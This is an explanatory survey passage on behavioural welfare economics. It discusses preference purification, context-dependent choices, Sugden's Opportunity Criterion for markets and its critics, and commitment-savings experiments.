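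A man with none of Joe's failings could feel the same pull towards the dish in front. He would have the self-control to resist if he had judged the other dish better, but he hasn't. Infante and colleagues think he would violate no principle of sound reasoning by taking the dish in front, so he could choose just as Joe does.

A defender of purification could insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit. The director might be unable to find out which ranking he would invent, and even if she could, it would be his invention rather than a preference latent in Joe.

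This conclusion holds only if Joe's tastes and the facts leave cake and fruit unranked. For some customers, they will rank one above the other. A man who would give up cake for good if he knew what it was doing to his arteries, for example, has a latent preference that information would bring out. But the director can't infer that a customer is like this man just because his choices change with the display.

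### Savage changes his mind

Savage seems to be a real example of someone purifying his own preferences. In his version of the Allais gambles, described earlier, he at first preferred Gambles 1 and 4, a pair that violates the theory he was defending. He then set out the prizes by ticket number and reduced both decisions to whether he would exchange an outright gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he concluded that he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original choices.

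Infante and colleagues point out that Savage resolved the conflict by adding a third choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. Expected utility theory requires his answers to all three choices to match, but it doesn't require him to use the third as his guide. He seems to have done so because he felt more confident about it. The third choice includes a certain $500,000, as Gamble 1 does, so it is not surprising that it made him cautious again. If he had trusted his initial preference for Gamble 4 instead, he could have switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and been just as consistent.

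Savage's revision shows that someone who accepts the theory can find consistent preferences he is willing to live with. He had made a mistake by his own standard, as had the participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment who revised choices that broke axioms they had endorsed. But his revision doesn't show that he preferred Gamble 3 before he reflected, or what someone who rejects the theory would prefer.

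Bleichrodt and colleagues' correction would attribute the Allais choices to how people weight probabilities. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds about 0.088 to the prize's weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds about 0.009. The step to certainty adds about ten times as much, which can explain why people avoid risk in the first situation and accept it in the second.

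Infante and colleagues ask where the error is. The experimenter tells people all the probabilities, so they can correctly state that there is a 1% chance of winning nothing. They choose as if they had a false belief about the odds, even though they know them. The woman who insured her garden party, by contrast, thought rain was more likely than the records showed.

### Joe at the counter and Joe at the mirror

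The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends preference purification with a fuller account of preference. In his view, to prefer fruit to cake is to rank it higher after considering everything you think bears on the comparison. This would explain why preferences should be consistent. If fruit is more valuable than cake, all things considered, and cake is more valuable than crisps, then fruit must be more valuable than crisps. But Hausman accepts that sound reasoning may leave some pairs of options unranked, as it did for SuperReasoner.

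*On the Econ within* (Hausman 2016) replies to the critique by denying that purification needs an inner agent. Hausman gives the example of a man who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. He takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to the man than the pleasure of sweets, so the man would prefer fruit if he were free of error. People often judge what their friends really want in this way. Hausman also claims less for purified preferences than many economists do, since he treats them as evidence of what is good for someone rather than as what makes it good.

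Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, respond by describing the man in more detail. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people should sometimes be spontaneous. He regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror. At the counter, he would regret having to eat the fruit if he found he had not brought enough money for the cake. Asking Joe which of these is his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

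However, their Joe differs slightly from the man Hausman described. Suppose a customer at the counter, with the cake in front of him, says he would be better off with the fruit, then takes the cake anyway. His judgement is the same at the counter and at the mirror, and only his action differs. An observer could find out which kind of customer someone is by asking him in both places. Hausman's evidence is good if the answers agree, but regret after the meal doesn't show that they do.

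Hausman also suggests that experimenters could elicit preferences in settings that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that it is hard to know which settings those are. An experimenter can ask someone to choose between two options or to say how much money each is worth to her. Neither method is obviously biased, but for some pairs of options, people tend to choose one and put a higher value on the other.

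### Attitudes that fit together

If no inner agent holds the purified preferences, Hausman needs to explain what they are. The philosopher Lukas Beck has proposed defining them as the preferences a person would have if his attitudes were changed just enough to be coherent. On this definition, rationality depends on how a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of how he came to have them.

Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes he has to choose the fruit to do so, and knows the choice is up to him, yet intends to take the cake. These attitudes conflict, but they wouldn't if he intended to take the fruit instead. He needn't have reasoned his way to this result, since a friend could have pointed out the conflict.

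Beck's definition answers part of the critique, because it gives the observer a standard of error that doesn't depend on hidden reasoning. But a conflict can have more than one solution. Joe could also become coherent by giving up his intention to stay healthy, which is a single change too, or by realising that one slice of cake won't ruin his health.

Beck accepts that several coherent versions of a person may be equally close to the real one. He would break the tie with general knowledge, for example that good health is usually good for people. This may be a sensible way to judge what is good for Joe, but the observer would then be choosing between fruit and cake by what is good for most people, because Joe's own attitudes don't settle the question.

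### Reasoning from present concerns

Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021) identifies a dilemma for anyone who believes in latent preferences. If people already have these preferences, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is hardly a plausible account of the Allais choices. If latent preferences are only what people would want in better circumstances, they may have no connection with what people want now. For example, someone who knew every published fact might have no desire to read, but this doesn't show that reading is pointless for anyone else.

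Thoma's solution starts with a person's current desires about the features of the options, such as wanting food to be cheap, tasty and healthy. A latent preference is then one the person would reach by sound, well-informed reasoning from those desires. Thoma gives the example of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes up a mince pie for an inferior snack because she wrongly thinks the pie contains meat. Given her own desires, this is a mistake, and an observer can recognise it without supposing that some part of her had already reasoned correctly.

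Sugden replies that people's concerns may vary with context as much as their choices do. He thinks "context-dependence goes all the way down". Joe may care more about pleasure when he is at the counter than when he is at the mirror. Sound reasoning from his concerns at the time would then lead him to choose cake at the counter and fruit at the mirror, so his choice of cake may not come from bad reasoning.

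Sugden supports this with the focusing illusion, which is good evidence that the weight people give to their concerns can shift. But it doesn't show that every weight shifts enough to matter. Wherever the pie is placed, the vegetarian presumably doesn't want meat, so Thoma's account can work for her even if it fails for Joe.

Thoma doesn't expect sound reasoning to produce a complete ranking. Someone choosing between an expensive, healthy snack and a cheap, unhealthy one may have no single correct way to weigh price against health. She would then leave the options unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel do. So she and Sugden agree that there may be no latent preference between cake and fruit, and disagree mainly about whether economists should keep ranking options at all.

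### When attitudes are imprecise

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, accepts that rationality requires consistent preferences but denies that this justifies economists in measuring welfare as though people had them. Drivers in a country ought to keep to the same side of the road, but this requirement doesn't determine which side. Similarly, a person may have to adopt some consistent ranking even though neither the theory of rationality nor her own attitudes determine which one.

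This can happen when people want something vague. Suppose you want a tasteful flat but don't care how tasteful it is. An agent shows you a long series of flats, from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful, each differing from the next by one ornate door handle. A single handle never seems to make a flat tasteful, so you are indifferent between each flat and the next, but you prefer the last to the first. To be consistent, you would have to let one particular handle make the difference, and your taste doesn't determine which one.

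A person may also have precise desires but no precise way of combining them. Thoma compares three flats at the same rent.

| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Near |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium |

A tenant who picks whichever flat is better on more counts will prefer D to C, E to D and C to E. If an estate agent charges her €50 each time she switches flats, she can pay €150 and end up with the flat she started with. Thoma finds this kind of argument for consistency the most persuasive. But Infante and colleagues note that someone who never exchanges anything also avoids such losses, even though no fixed ranking of the flats explains her behaviour.

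Even if the tenant should adopt a consistent ranking, her desires for space, short journeys and greenery may not determine which one. She may have no settled preference between C and D, or between C and a range of larger flats in D's building. This would differ from indifference, because if she were exactly indifferent between C and D, any extra space would make D better than C.

Attitudes to risk can be imprecise as well. Savage made his Allais choices consistent in the more cautious way, but he could have done so in the bolder way. Thoma suspects there is often no psychological fact about which way better reflects a person's attitude to risk.

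She doesn't measure how often people's attitudes are imprecise in these ways, and she accepts that inconsistent choices can have other causes. Her argument against purification therefore applies only where people's attitudes allow more than one consistent ranking. An economist could ask them to choose one, but this would be impractical for a large population and would make a model for reconstructing their preferences unnecessary.

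An economist who chooses a ranking for people may interfere with some who are doing themselves no harm. Someone who keeps changing her mind between two flats, without losing anything by it, is not acting against her interests if those interests don't favour either flat. The economist may also bring in his own values. Thoma thinks this happens when advocates of nudging presume people really prefer the healthier option. She doesn't object to using such values if economists do so openly and under democratic control, but they should then stop claiming to measure only what people themselves want.

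An economist or official who needs a precise figure, such as a health weight, can still regularise people's answers. Infante and colleagues compare this with assigning a man with two homes to one of them in a model of where unemployed people live. Either simplification is reasonable as long as nobody claims that it reveals the man's true home or people's true preferences.

### Preferences that change with the context

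People may have true preferences that change with the context. Joe would then prefer cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is, without making a mistake either time. Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that economists needn't abandon true preferences in that case, but should find out why a particular person's choices vary, because the cause determines whether they may correct those choices. If Joe took the cake because a tall stand hid the fruit, they have a reason to disregard his choice, but they may not disregard it if he saw both and was more drawn to the one in front.

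Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, show that an economist who accepts that choices vary with context must give up one of two principles. The first is that whatever a person chooses in a context is better for that person in that context. The second is that what is better for the person doesn't depend on the context. If Joe chooses cake under one display and fruit under another, the first principle implies that cake is better for him under one display and fruit under the other, which contradicts the second. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev conclude that economists who choose between these principles are making a value judgement.

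The first principle is harder to accept in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of the participants told that a programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. In another group, told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% preferred it. Under the first principle, which programme is better could depend on the wording, even though the wording doesn't change who would live or die.

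For Joe's lunch, the first principle is more plausible, but it doesn't help the director. Whichever dish she puts in front, he will get what he prefers in that context, and she has no ranking that favours one display over the other. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *The view from Manywhere*, accept that preferences vary with context and propose self-determination as the standard instead. They ask whether a person is aware of several contexts in which he might choose.

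### Mistakes that survive the critique

Sugden accepts that there is still a preference to recover when someone makes a plain factual mistake, as Norma did. The same is true of the vegetarian who misjudged the mince pie, the household on the wrong electricity tariff and the woman who overestimated the chance of rain, because each would presumably want the same things after learning the facts. The observer can correct such mistakes without reconstructing a complete ranking. To advise the household, for example, he needs to know only that it would rather pay less for the same electricity.

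Some failures of self-control also involve a preference that an observer could recover. Thoma and Sugden both allow that a person who gives in to temptation may be acting against a preference he really has. A smoker who wants to quit even while lighting a cigarette has a preference that an observer could respect. The case for such a preference is weaker if he wants to quit only the next morning, because he may have been weighing health and pleasure differently the night before.

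Other inconsistencies are harder to correct. The cafeteria director can label the mince pie and move the cake stand that hides the apples. But some customers who can see every dish and know what is in it will still take whichever is in front, and they may have no latent preference that could settle what she should put there.

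## Judging opportunities instead of preferences

A friend who can give the woman either a mug or $5 can let her choose. She might have chosen differently if he had handed her the mug first, but she will get what she wants at the time he asks. Sugden applies this idea to whole economies, judging them by what people are free to choose rather than by whether they choose well.

In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden explains why he wanted such a standard. Economists have traditionally favoured competitive markets because markets satisfy people's preferences, provided those preferences are consistent. He suspected that markets have merit even without this consistency, because producers profit by supplying whatever people want and will pay for, whatever their reasons. Economists call this consumer sovereignty. He first wrote up the standard in *The responsibility criterion* (Sugden, 2003)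 and published it under a new name in *The Opportunity Criterion* (Sugden, 2004).

### An option that one person might want

Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, imagines going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and passing a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. He is thirsty but usually dislikes sweet drinks, and after some hesitation he buys one. If the cans had been on a lower shelf, he would have seen them and left without one. So the purchase doesn't show a settled preference for the drink. He still values having been free to buy it, and this judgement doesn't change when he thinks it over, unlike his wish for the drink.

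For one person, then, adding an option is a gain if she might want it. To make this precise, Sugden considers all the rankings that she might turn out to have. Write w ≥* v if every one of them places w at least as high as v. An opportunity set R is then at least as good for her as another set S if

for every v in S there is some w in R such that w ≥* v.

A menu of soup and pie is better for a diner than a menu of soup alone if she might ever prefer pie. Adding the same soup at double the price doesn't improve the menu for her, because she would never prefer to pay more for it.

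Sugden tests the idea on a case where freedom seems to do harm. A man, again called Joe, can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. When Joe is unhappy he likes risk and prefers the ticket to £11, but when he is happy he prefers £9 to the ticket. His mood at each stage is random. If he starts out unhappy, he buys the ticket, and half the time he will then be happy and sell it, losing £2 for nothing.

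Sugden assigns numbers to how good each outcome looks to Joe in each mood. They imply these average values for three possible rules.

| Rule | Value to unhappy Joe | Value to happy Joe |
|---|---|---|
| He may buy, and may sell later | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| He may buy but not sell | 2 | −2 |
| He may not buy | 0 | 0 |

Unhappy Joe would like to stop his happier self from selling, and happy Joe would like to stop his unhappy self from buying. Neither likes the first rule best, and no weighted average of the two columns ranks it highest.

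Sugden nevertheless ranks the first rule highest. He thinks of Joe as the person who wants to buy when he buys and wants to sell when he sells, and who can regard both actions as his own. He then applies the test to each stage separately. Once Joe has the ticket, he can no longer get his full £11 back, and he might want either to keep the ticket or to take the £9. Being free to sell is therefore better than having to keep it. At the first stage, he might or might not want to buy, so being free to buy is better too.

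This shows that someone can value such freedom without contradicting himself, but not that everyone does. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, objects that Sugden sides with the self who acts at each moment, although people often identify with the self who makes plans. Sugden's reasoning also gives no value to an option to restrict one's own later choices, which some people clearly want. Sugden regards these people as exceptions.

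### Two people, money and coffee

The rule for one person doesn't extend directly to a whole economy. Ten customers may each be free to buy the last bag of coffee in a shop, but they can't all buy it. *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2012) therefore uses a criterion about what people can do together. *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (Sugden, 2016) states it using the following terms.

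| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Regime | A list of opportunity sets, one for each person. Each set contains the changes to her holdings from which that person may choose one. |
| Feasible | A combination of changes, one for each person, is feasible if the gains and losses of each good add up to zero. |
| Allowable | A combination is allowable if each person's change is in her own opportunity set. |
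| Dominated | A person's change is dominated if her opportunity set contains another that gives her more money and the same amount of everything else. |
| Market-clearing | A regime is market-clearing if the changes that people actually choose from it are feasible together. |

A regime satisfies the Opportunity Criterion if

1. it is market-clearing, and
2. in every feasible combination that is not allowable, at least one person's change is dominated in that person's opportunity set.

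In other words, people must not lack any feasible combination of choices that they might all want to make.

Suppose that Ann has £20 and six bags of coffee, while Ben has £30 and two bags. If the government bans trade, each has only one option, which is to change nothing. This regime is market-clearing because they both "choose" that option. Without the ban, Ann could give Ben two bags for £8. This trade is feasible, since he gains the coffee she gives up and she gains the money he pays, but the ban means it is not allowable. It is also not dominated for either of them, because neither has another way to make the same change in coffee. They might both want this trade and can't make it, so the ban fails the criterion.

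Now suppose they may trade as much coffee as they can at £4 a bag. At this price Ann decides to sell three bags and Ben decides to buy three, so the market clears. Let m be the change in a person's money and c the change in her coffee, in bags. Each opportunity set contains the changes for which

m + 4c = 0.

To see that this regime passes, take any feasible combination of changes. Ann's and Ben's changes in money add up to zero, and so do their changes in coffee. It follows that

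(m + 4c for Ann) + (m + 4c for Ben) = 0.

If both terms are zero, both changes are on the price line and the combination is allowable. If not, one of the terms is negative, and the person it belongs to ends up with less money than if they had made the same change in coffee at £4 a bag. For example, if Ben pays £6 for two bags, Ann's term is 6 − 8 = −2, and she could have sold them for £8. If he pays £10, his own term is −2, and he could have bought them for £8. Either way, the change is dominated for one of them. That person can always afford the better trade, since it leaves them with the same coffee and more money. The same argument works for any number of people and goods.

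The proof doesn't depend on what Ann or Ben prefers. Ben may want three bags when the coffee is at eye level and one when it is on the bottom shelf, and the arithmetic will be the same. Sugden's only assumption about what people want is that they always welcome more money.

Sugden does need there to be a price at which the market clears, and whether there is one depends on how people behave. He proves that one exists if total demand changes smoothly with prices and if people want more money on balance when prices become extreme. The first condition would fail if, for example, a crowd of shoppers all stopped buying when the price reached £4. He can't derive the conditions from rational preferences, so he defends both as plausible generalisations about behaviour.

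This result is the counterpart of the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, according to which a competitive market reaches an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. That theorem requires consistent preferences. When people have them, the Opportunity Criterion is more demanding than this efficiency standard, because it covers every feasible trade they might conceivably want, not only those they would want given their actual preferences.

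However, the criterion doesn't help to choose between displays. If moving the coffee to the bottom shelf reduces Ben's demand, the market may clear at £3 instead of £4, but both regimes satisfy the criterion. Nor does it help the cafeteria director choose an order for her dishes. As long as her customers can see and reach every dish, they have the same options whatever the order, so she can put either the cake or the fruit in front. Sugden would say she doesn't need to find out which order is better for them.

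### Every group, and many copies of the economy

The Opportunity Criterion applies to everyone in an economy taken together, so it can allow a regime that deprives a smaller group. Suppose the government takes £5 from Ben, gives it to Ann, and then lets them trade at £4 a bag. If the market clears, this regime meets the criterion, because any feasible combination that would put Ben above his new price line would put Ann below hers.

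Sugden therefore adds a Strong Opportunity Criterion, which applies the second condition to every group of people. It counts only what the group's members could do with their own holdings. A group can be a single person, so everyone must be able to keep what she started with or have something better. Ben can't keep his £30 and two bags under the tax, so that regime fails. A market with a single price and no tax passes by the same proof as before, because when the members of any group trade among themselves, the values of their trades add up to zero.

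In economics, an outcome is in the core if no group could do better by trading only among its members. The Strong Opportunity Criterion applies the same idea to opportunities. It is also a substantial claim about property, since it rules out taking anything from Ben without giving him an option at least as good.

Regimes with more than one price can also pass in a small economy. Suppose Ann may sell coffee at £5 or buy it at £3, while Ben may buy at £5 or sell at £3. The buyer and seller face the same price whether Ann sells to Ben or Ben sells to Ann. Ben buys some coffee from Ann at £5, and the regime satisfies even the strong criterion.

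Suppose there is also an exact copy of each person. One Ben could then sell a bag to the other for £4. The seller would get £1 more than the regime offers him, and the buyer would pay £1 less. They might both want this trade, but the regime doesn't allow it and offers neither of them anything better, so the regime now fails the test.

Sugden proves that this happens generally. If a regime satisfies the strong criterion however many times the economy is copied, then for any positive distance ε there are prices at which every affordable trade is within ε of being allowable or dominated. So in a large enough economy, only regimes that closely resemble a competitive market satisfy the criterion. The economist Francis Edgeworth conjectured the corresponding result for the core in 1881.

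Together, the two theorems show that the regimes satisfying the strong criterion are nearly the same as those of a competitive market. This result is for an economy in which people only exchange what they already have and each person has many exact counterparts. In a village with one seller and one buyer, regimes quite unlike a market can also satisfy the criterion.

### Traders who profit from inconsistent customers

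A market might seem to let clever traders take money from people whose preferences are inconsistent. Economists call such a scheme a money pump, and the tenant who paid three €50 fees and ended up back in her original flat fell victim to one.

Sugden modelled this in 2004 with an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers who are not rational. In equilibrium, the economy satisfies the Opportunity Criterion. The coffee example shows how competition can produce this result. A trader who buys from Ann at £3 and sells to Ben at £5 makes £2 on every bag. A rival can take the business by offering Ann £3.50 and charging Ben £4.50, and a third can undercut the rival. This continues until Ann and Ben face nearly the same price. In the same way, rival estate agents would bid down the €50 fee until it barely covered the cost of moving the tenant. She could still end up back where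 she started, but she would pay little in fees.

Sugden thinks this result can be interpreted as showing that money pumps are benign overall when traders compete, in the sense that the traders' search for profit opens up trades that people might want. But the tenant does not get her fees back. Sugden's later model also assumes that the context in which people choose is fixed, so his theorems about single prices don't cover sellers who compete by changing the display instead of the price.

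McQuillin and Sugden extend the analysis to an economy that lasts for several periods, in which people can store goods and may change their minds. They prove that competitive markets still provide as much opportunity as possible, by letting a person's earlier and later selves make voluntary exchanges. In a simple case, the market lets Joe buy his lottery ticket when he is unhappy and sell it when he is happy.

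### Advice to citizens

These theorems give people a reason to want markets only if they value opportunity. Sugden argues that they should, and he starts by asking who the economist is advising. Most welfare economists write as if for a planner who wants to help people and needs to know what is good for them. Sugden addresses citizens, each of whom wants to know which rules would serve her own interests and might be acceptable to the others. He takes this approach, which philosophers call contractarian, from the economist James Buchanan, who thought of politics, like trade, as cooperation from which everyone can expect to gain.

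Sugden compares himself to a financial adviser. Suppose you are 30 and choosing a pension plan. You don't know whether at 75 you will want to take a world cruise, pay for your own care, help your children buy homes or leave your money to a charity for stray dogs. You can still see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one, other things being equal. The adviser can tell you this without judging what matters in your life, and you don't need to decide now what you will want later to accept it.

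The example works well because the larger pension can buy everything that the smaller one can. Someone choosing between a larger pension and a smaller one with guaranteed nursing care would be harder to advise, because she would have to think about what she is likely to want.

In *Voluntary agreements*, Sunstein (2021) argues that what matters about voluntary agreements is people's welfare. When people lack information or are biased, he sees reason to help them with nudges, and potentially with mandates and bans. For example, he supports average fuel-efficiency standards for car manufacturers because he thinks buyers give too little attention to fuel costs, even when a label shows them.

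Sugden replies that Sunstein is answering a different question. Sunstein judges from outside whether people's choices deserve respect, while Sugden is advising the people who make them. He accepts some corrections. Most people would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could welcome a regulator who makes insurers display the important clauses prominently. But he doubts that car buyers believe they are neglecting fuel costs. Until they do, he thinks, nobody can recommend the fuel rules to them on the grounds that the rules serve their interests as they themselves judge them.

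Sunstein and Sugden would recommend different policies for a driver who ignores fuel costs and wrongly denies it. Sunstein would let a regulator help him, while Sugden would have to persuade him first. Sugden's position protects people from officials who misjudge what they want, but it leaves them exposed to mistakes they don't recognise.

Anyone who takes welfare as the standard must also decide whose judgement of it to use when a policy changes what people want. van Emmerick and Dold (2022), in *Opportunity, not Welfare*, illustrate this with two rules about road accidents. Under a negligence rule drivers pay only if they were careless, and under strict liability they always pay. Suppose that precautions and accidents together cost 70 under negligence and 75 under strict liability, so the negligence rule looks better beforehand. After a government adopts it, drivers suffer more than they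 expected from having injured people, and pedestrians become more afraid of walking, each adding 5 to the cost. The total is then 80, so strict liability now looks better.

van Emmerick and Dold conclude that opportunity is the better standard for law. Their example supports only part of this. The drivers made a false prediction, which an observer could correct without giving up on welfare. The pedestrians are a better case, since their new fear may be neither more nor less accurate than their old confidence. Even so, to choose between the rules by opportunity, a legislator would have to weigh a pedestrian's freedom to walk against a driver's freedom to take fewer precautions.

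In *Sugden's community of advantage*, Brennan and Kliemt (2021) question whether Sugden can defend markets and also rely on agreement. Many citizens vote against the free-market policies he favours, so the agreement seems to be missing. Sugden answers that he is only giving advice, which voters may reject. He accepts that people can want one thing as voters and another as shoppers. For example, residents may vote to protect the small shops in their town and then drive to the new hypermarket. He addresses them as shoppers, but doesn't claim that what they want as shoppers has more authority than what they want as voters.

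A different criticism comes from psychology. *Taking psychology seriously* treats Sugden's standard as a step in the right direction but insufficient, partly because of how it handles people's sense of agency. Sugden had already replied to a similar criticism by comparing agency with health. Both contribute to well-being, and a person can consider either when she chooses, for instance, between a well-paid job and a more interesting one. In his view, opportunity comes before such goods because people pursue them by choosing among the opportunities they have.

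### Which set is larger?

Unlike the citizen comparing two pensions, people making real choices often can't see which option offers more. Suppose one cafeteria serves soup, pie and salad, and another serves soup, pie and curry. Neither menu contains the other, so Sugden's rule for one person doesn't rank them unless every preference a customer might have favours the same menu.

The obvious solution is to count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, prove that three plausible principles leave no alternative:

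1. Any two menus with only one option offer the same freedom, namely none.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, these principles imply that menus should be ranked by how many options they contain. By the first principle, a traveller who can only take the train and another who can only take a red car are equally free. If both can now also use a blue car, they are still equally free by the third principle, although one can choose between a train and a car and the other can choose only the colour of the car. Repeating such steps shows that any two menus of the same length offer the same freedom, and the second principle then makes longer menus freer than shorter ones.

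Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle "naive". The third principle seems to be at fault, because the option of a blue car adds more when the other option is a train than when it is a red car. But this claim requires an observer to judge that the two cars are similar in the ways that matter, and a collector of blue cars might disagree.

Sugden wants to define opportunity without using preferences, and one of Fumagalli's central objections is that it is hard to measure how varied a set of options is without information about what people prefer. Fumagalli also notes, and Sugden concedes, that Sugden has to rely on contestable ideas of what is normal or reasonable to say which preferences a person "might" have. Economists who reconstruct latent preferences face the same difficulty.

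The Opportunity Criterion mostly avoids this problem, because it doesn't measure anyone's opportunity set. It relies on a single judgement about wants, that people always welcome more money. But it can only pass or fail a regime. If the government limits Ann and Ben to trading five bags, the regime fails because they might want to trade six, and a total ban fails too. The criterion by itself doesn't rank the limit above the ban, even if neither would ever want to trade more than three bags.

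### Comparing regimes

Bernheim pointed out this limitation, and in 2021 Sugden sketched a way to remove it. He defines a group's interactive opportunity set as all the feasible combinations that are either allowable or dominated for at least one member. A regime that satisfies the strong criterion makes these sets as large as possible. One regime offers more interactive opportunity than another if its sets contain the other's. The limit of five bags now ranks above the ban, since it leaves open everything that the ban does and more. But a ban on trading coffee and a ban on trading tea still couldn't be ranked against each other, because each leaves open trades that the other prevents.

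Sugden's example concerns two economies with a complete barrier between them. Suppose coffee sells for £3 in the first and £5 in the second, and then for £4 in both once the barrier is removed. Before, a seller in the first economy and a buyer in the second might both have wanted to trade at £4, but the barrier stopped them. Now they can trade, and people within each economy can still do together everything they could before, or else one of them has something better, so interactive opportunity has increased.

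Individual opportunity has not increased for everyone. Someone who used to buy three bags for £9 in the cheap economy now has to pay £12. Sugden does not count the old trade as a loss in his comparison because the seller now has a better offer. That may be a good reason for the seller to want free trade, but it gives the buyer little reason to want it, and Sugden's advice is meant to be acceptable to both.

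Crettez (2022), in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, suggests a way to protect him. A reform is admissible if the new regime satisfies the strong criterion and everyone can stick to what they chose before. In the case of free trade, a government can arrange this by paying each person

(new price − old price) × the amount that person used to buy,

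where a sale counts as a negative purchase. The buyer receives (£4 − £3) × 3 = £3, so he can still have his three bags for £9 of his own money. The person who used to sell them pays £3, and still receives £9 for selling three bags. The payments within each economy add up to zero because purchases there used to equal sales.

Both can also do things they couldn't do before. The buyer, for example, could buy only two bags and keep £4 instead of £3. But the strong criterion requires that the seller still be able to keep all her coffee and all her money, and she no longer can. The reform can pass only if her holdings after the payment count as her starting point, so an economist who recommends it must first decide which holdings people are entitled to.

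### Who starts with what

Fumagalli compares preference and opportunity as foundations for welfare economics and finds opportunity no more reliable or informative. He accepts that latent preferences are often hard to reconstruct, but thinks economists can sometimes reconstruct them without supposing that anyone has an inner rational agent. He also argues that doing so need not make economists paternalists, since they can refuse to override choices they think are mistaken.

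He gives several reasons to doubt that more opportunity is always better. One is that a new option can harm everyone who receives it. Suppose two farmers can only cooperate and earn £300 each. If they gain the option of cheating, a farmer who cheats an honest partner earns £400 and leaves the partner with nothing, while two cheats earn £100 each. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both end up with £100. Sugden agrees that "more is better" doesn't apply to cases like this. He uses it for one person whose options grow while other people's behaviour stays the same, and uses the collective criterion for people who trade with each other.

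Part of this dispute is about what the standard is for. Fumagalli assesses both approaches mainly by how well they help economists promote welfare. Sugden can reply that he doesn't offer opportunity as a measure of welfare, but this is less effective against the objection that his own test is too strict. He says that a recommendation must serve each individual's interests as that person sees them, which a policy that affects millions of people will hardly ever do. An economist who relies on preferences can defend a policy that benefits most people and does no serious harm to the rest.

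The other objection that applies on Sugden's own terms is about distribution. The Opportunity Criterion doesn't rank any division of wealth above another, as the £5 tax on Ben showed. The strong criterion starts from people's present holdings. Fumagalli argues that if those holdings result from past injustice, agreements that start from them will tend to perpetuate it. He adds that many people, especially the poor and the disabled, would consider such terms unfair.

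Sugden replies that markets can't be fair in this sense. Each person's options depend on what others are willing to buy and sell, so everyone can have a wide range of options only if each person's range may grow or shrink as others use theirs. He also argues that complete equality of opportunity would conflict with freedom of choice. Fumagalli agrees that they conflict, but denies that this makes every large inequality acceptable. Under most theories of fairness, such inequalities should be reduced even if some efficiency is lost.

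In 2005 Sugden limited his claim to people who have something to trade that others value. Someone who starts with no money, no coffee and nothing else that anyone wants can't buy a bag at £4, so the only option in his opportunity set is to go without. If the market clears, the regime still satisfies both versions of the criterion.

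## When options or advisers change what people want

Sugden counts every extra option that a person might want as a gain for her. But some people ask for fewer options, as unhappy Joe did when he wanted to stop his happier self from selling the lottery ticket. Cafeterias, employers and advisers can also change what people want without changing their options. In these cases, an observer has no fixed preference to rely on and can't decide what to do from a list of the options alone.

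### Choosing to have fewer options

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a Philippine bank. They then offered a random 710 of them an account that locked up their savings until a date or amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, yet 202 clients (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined it, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

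An ordinary account lets a client do everything the locked one does and also withdraw early, so by Sugden's rule for one person it is better for anyone who might want to withdraw early. The 202 clients disagreed, choosing the locked account when they could have had the same interest without the restriction. Their savings grew, but that doesn't prove them right, since some may have gone without things they needed.

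People who want a restriction may still pick one that doesn't work. *When Commitment Fails* describes another experiment in the Philippines, in which people on low incomes could promise to save in regular instalments and set their own penalty for breaking the promise. The research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action reports that 27% of those offered this contract signed it, while 42% of another group accepted an account that restricted withdrawals. Offering the instalment contract raised average bank savings considerably, but 55% of the clients who signed it defaulted, possibly because they chose penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems.

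This can happen under the model of impatience used earlier for the snack orders. Suppose that skipping an instalment lets a client buy something worth 100 to her now but costs her 150 later. In advance, she wants to pay the instalment. On the day, with β = ½, she counts the later cost as only 75, so she will skip unless she faces an immediate penalty of more than 25. If she wrongly thinks her β is 0.6, she expects to count the later cost as 90, so she sets herself a penalty of 11. She then skips the instalment anyway and loses the 11 too.

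Sugden (2010) responds by proposing that we think of people as responsible rather than rational agents. A responsible agent regards everything she has done and will do as her own, even if her choices don't follow a consistent plan. A worker who orders fruit for next week and then eats a Mars bar instead can own both decisions. In Sugden's account, she has delegated next week's decision to her future self.

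He accepts that some people want others to hold them to a plan, for instance to resist an addictive product, and he doesn't call them irresponsible in the ordinary sense. But he asks what public policy should do for them. In a market, a client can open a locked account, but she can also find a way out, such as a loan against the locked savings. The lock then works only if the government bans a loan that both she and the lender want by that time.

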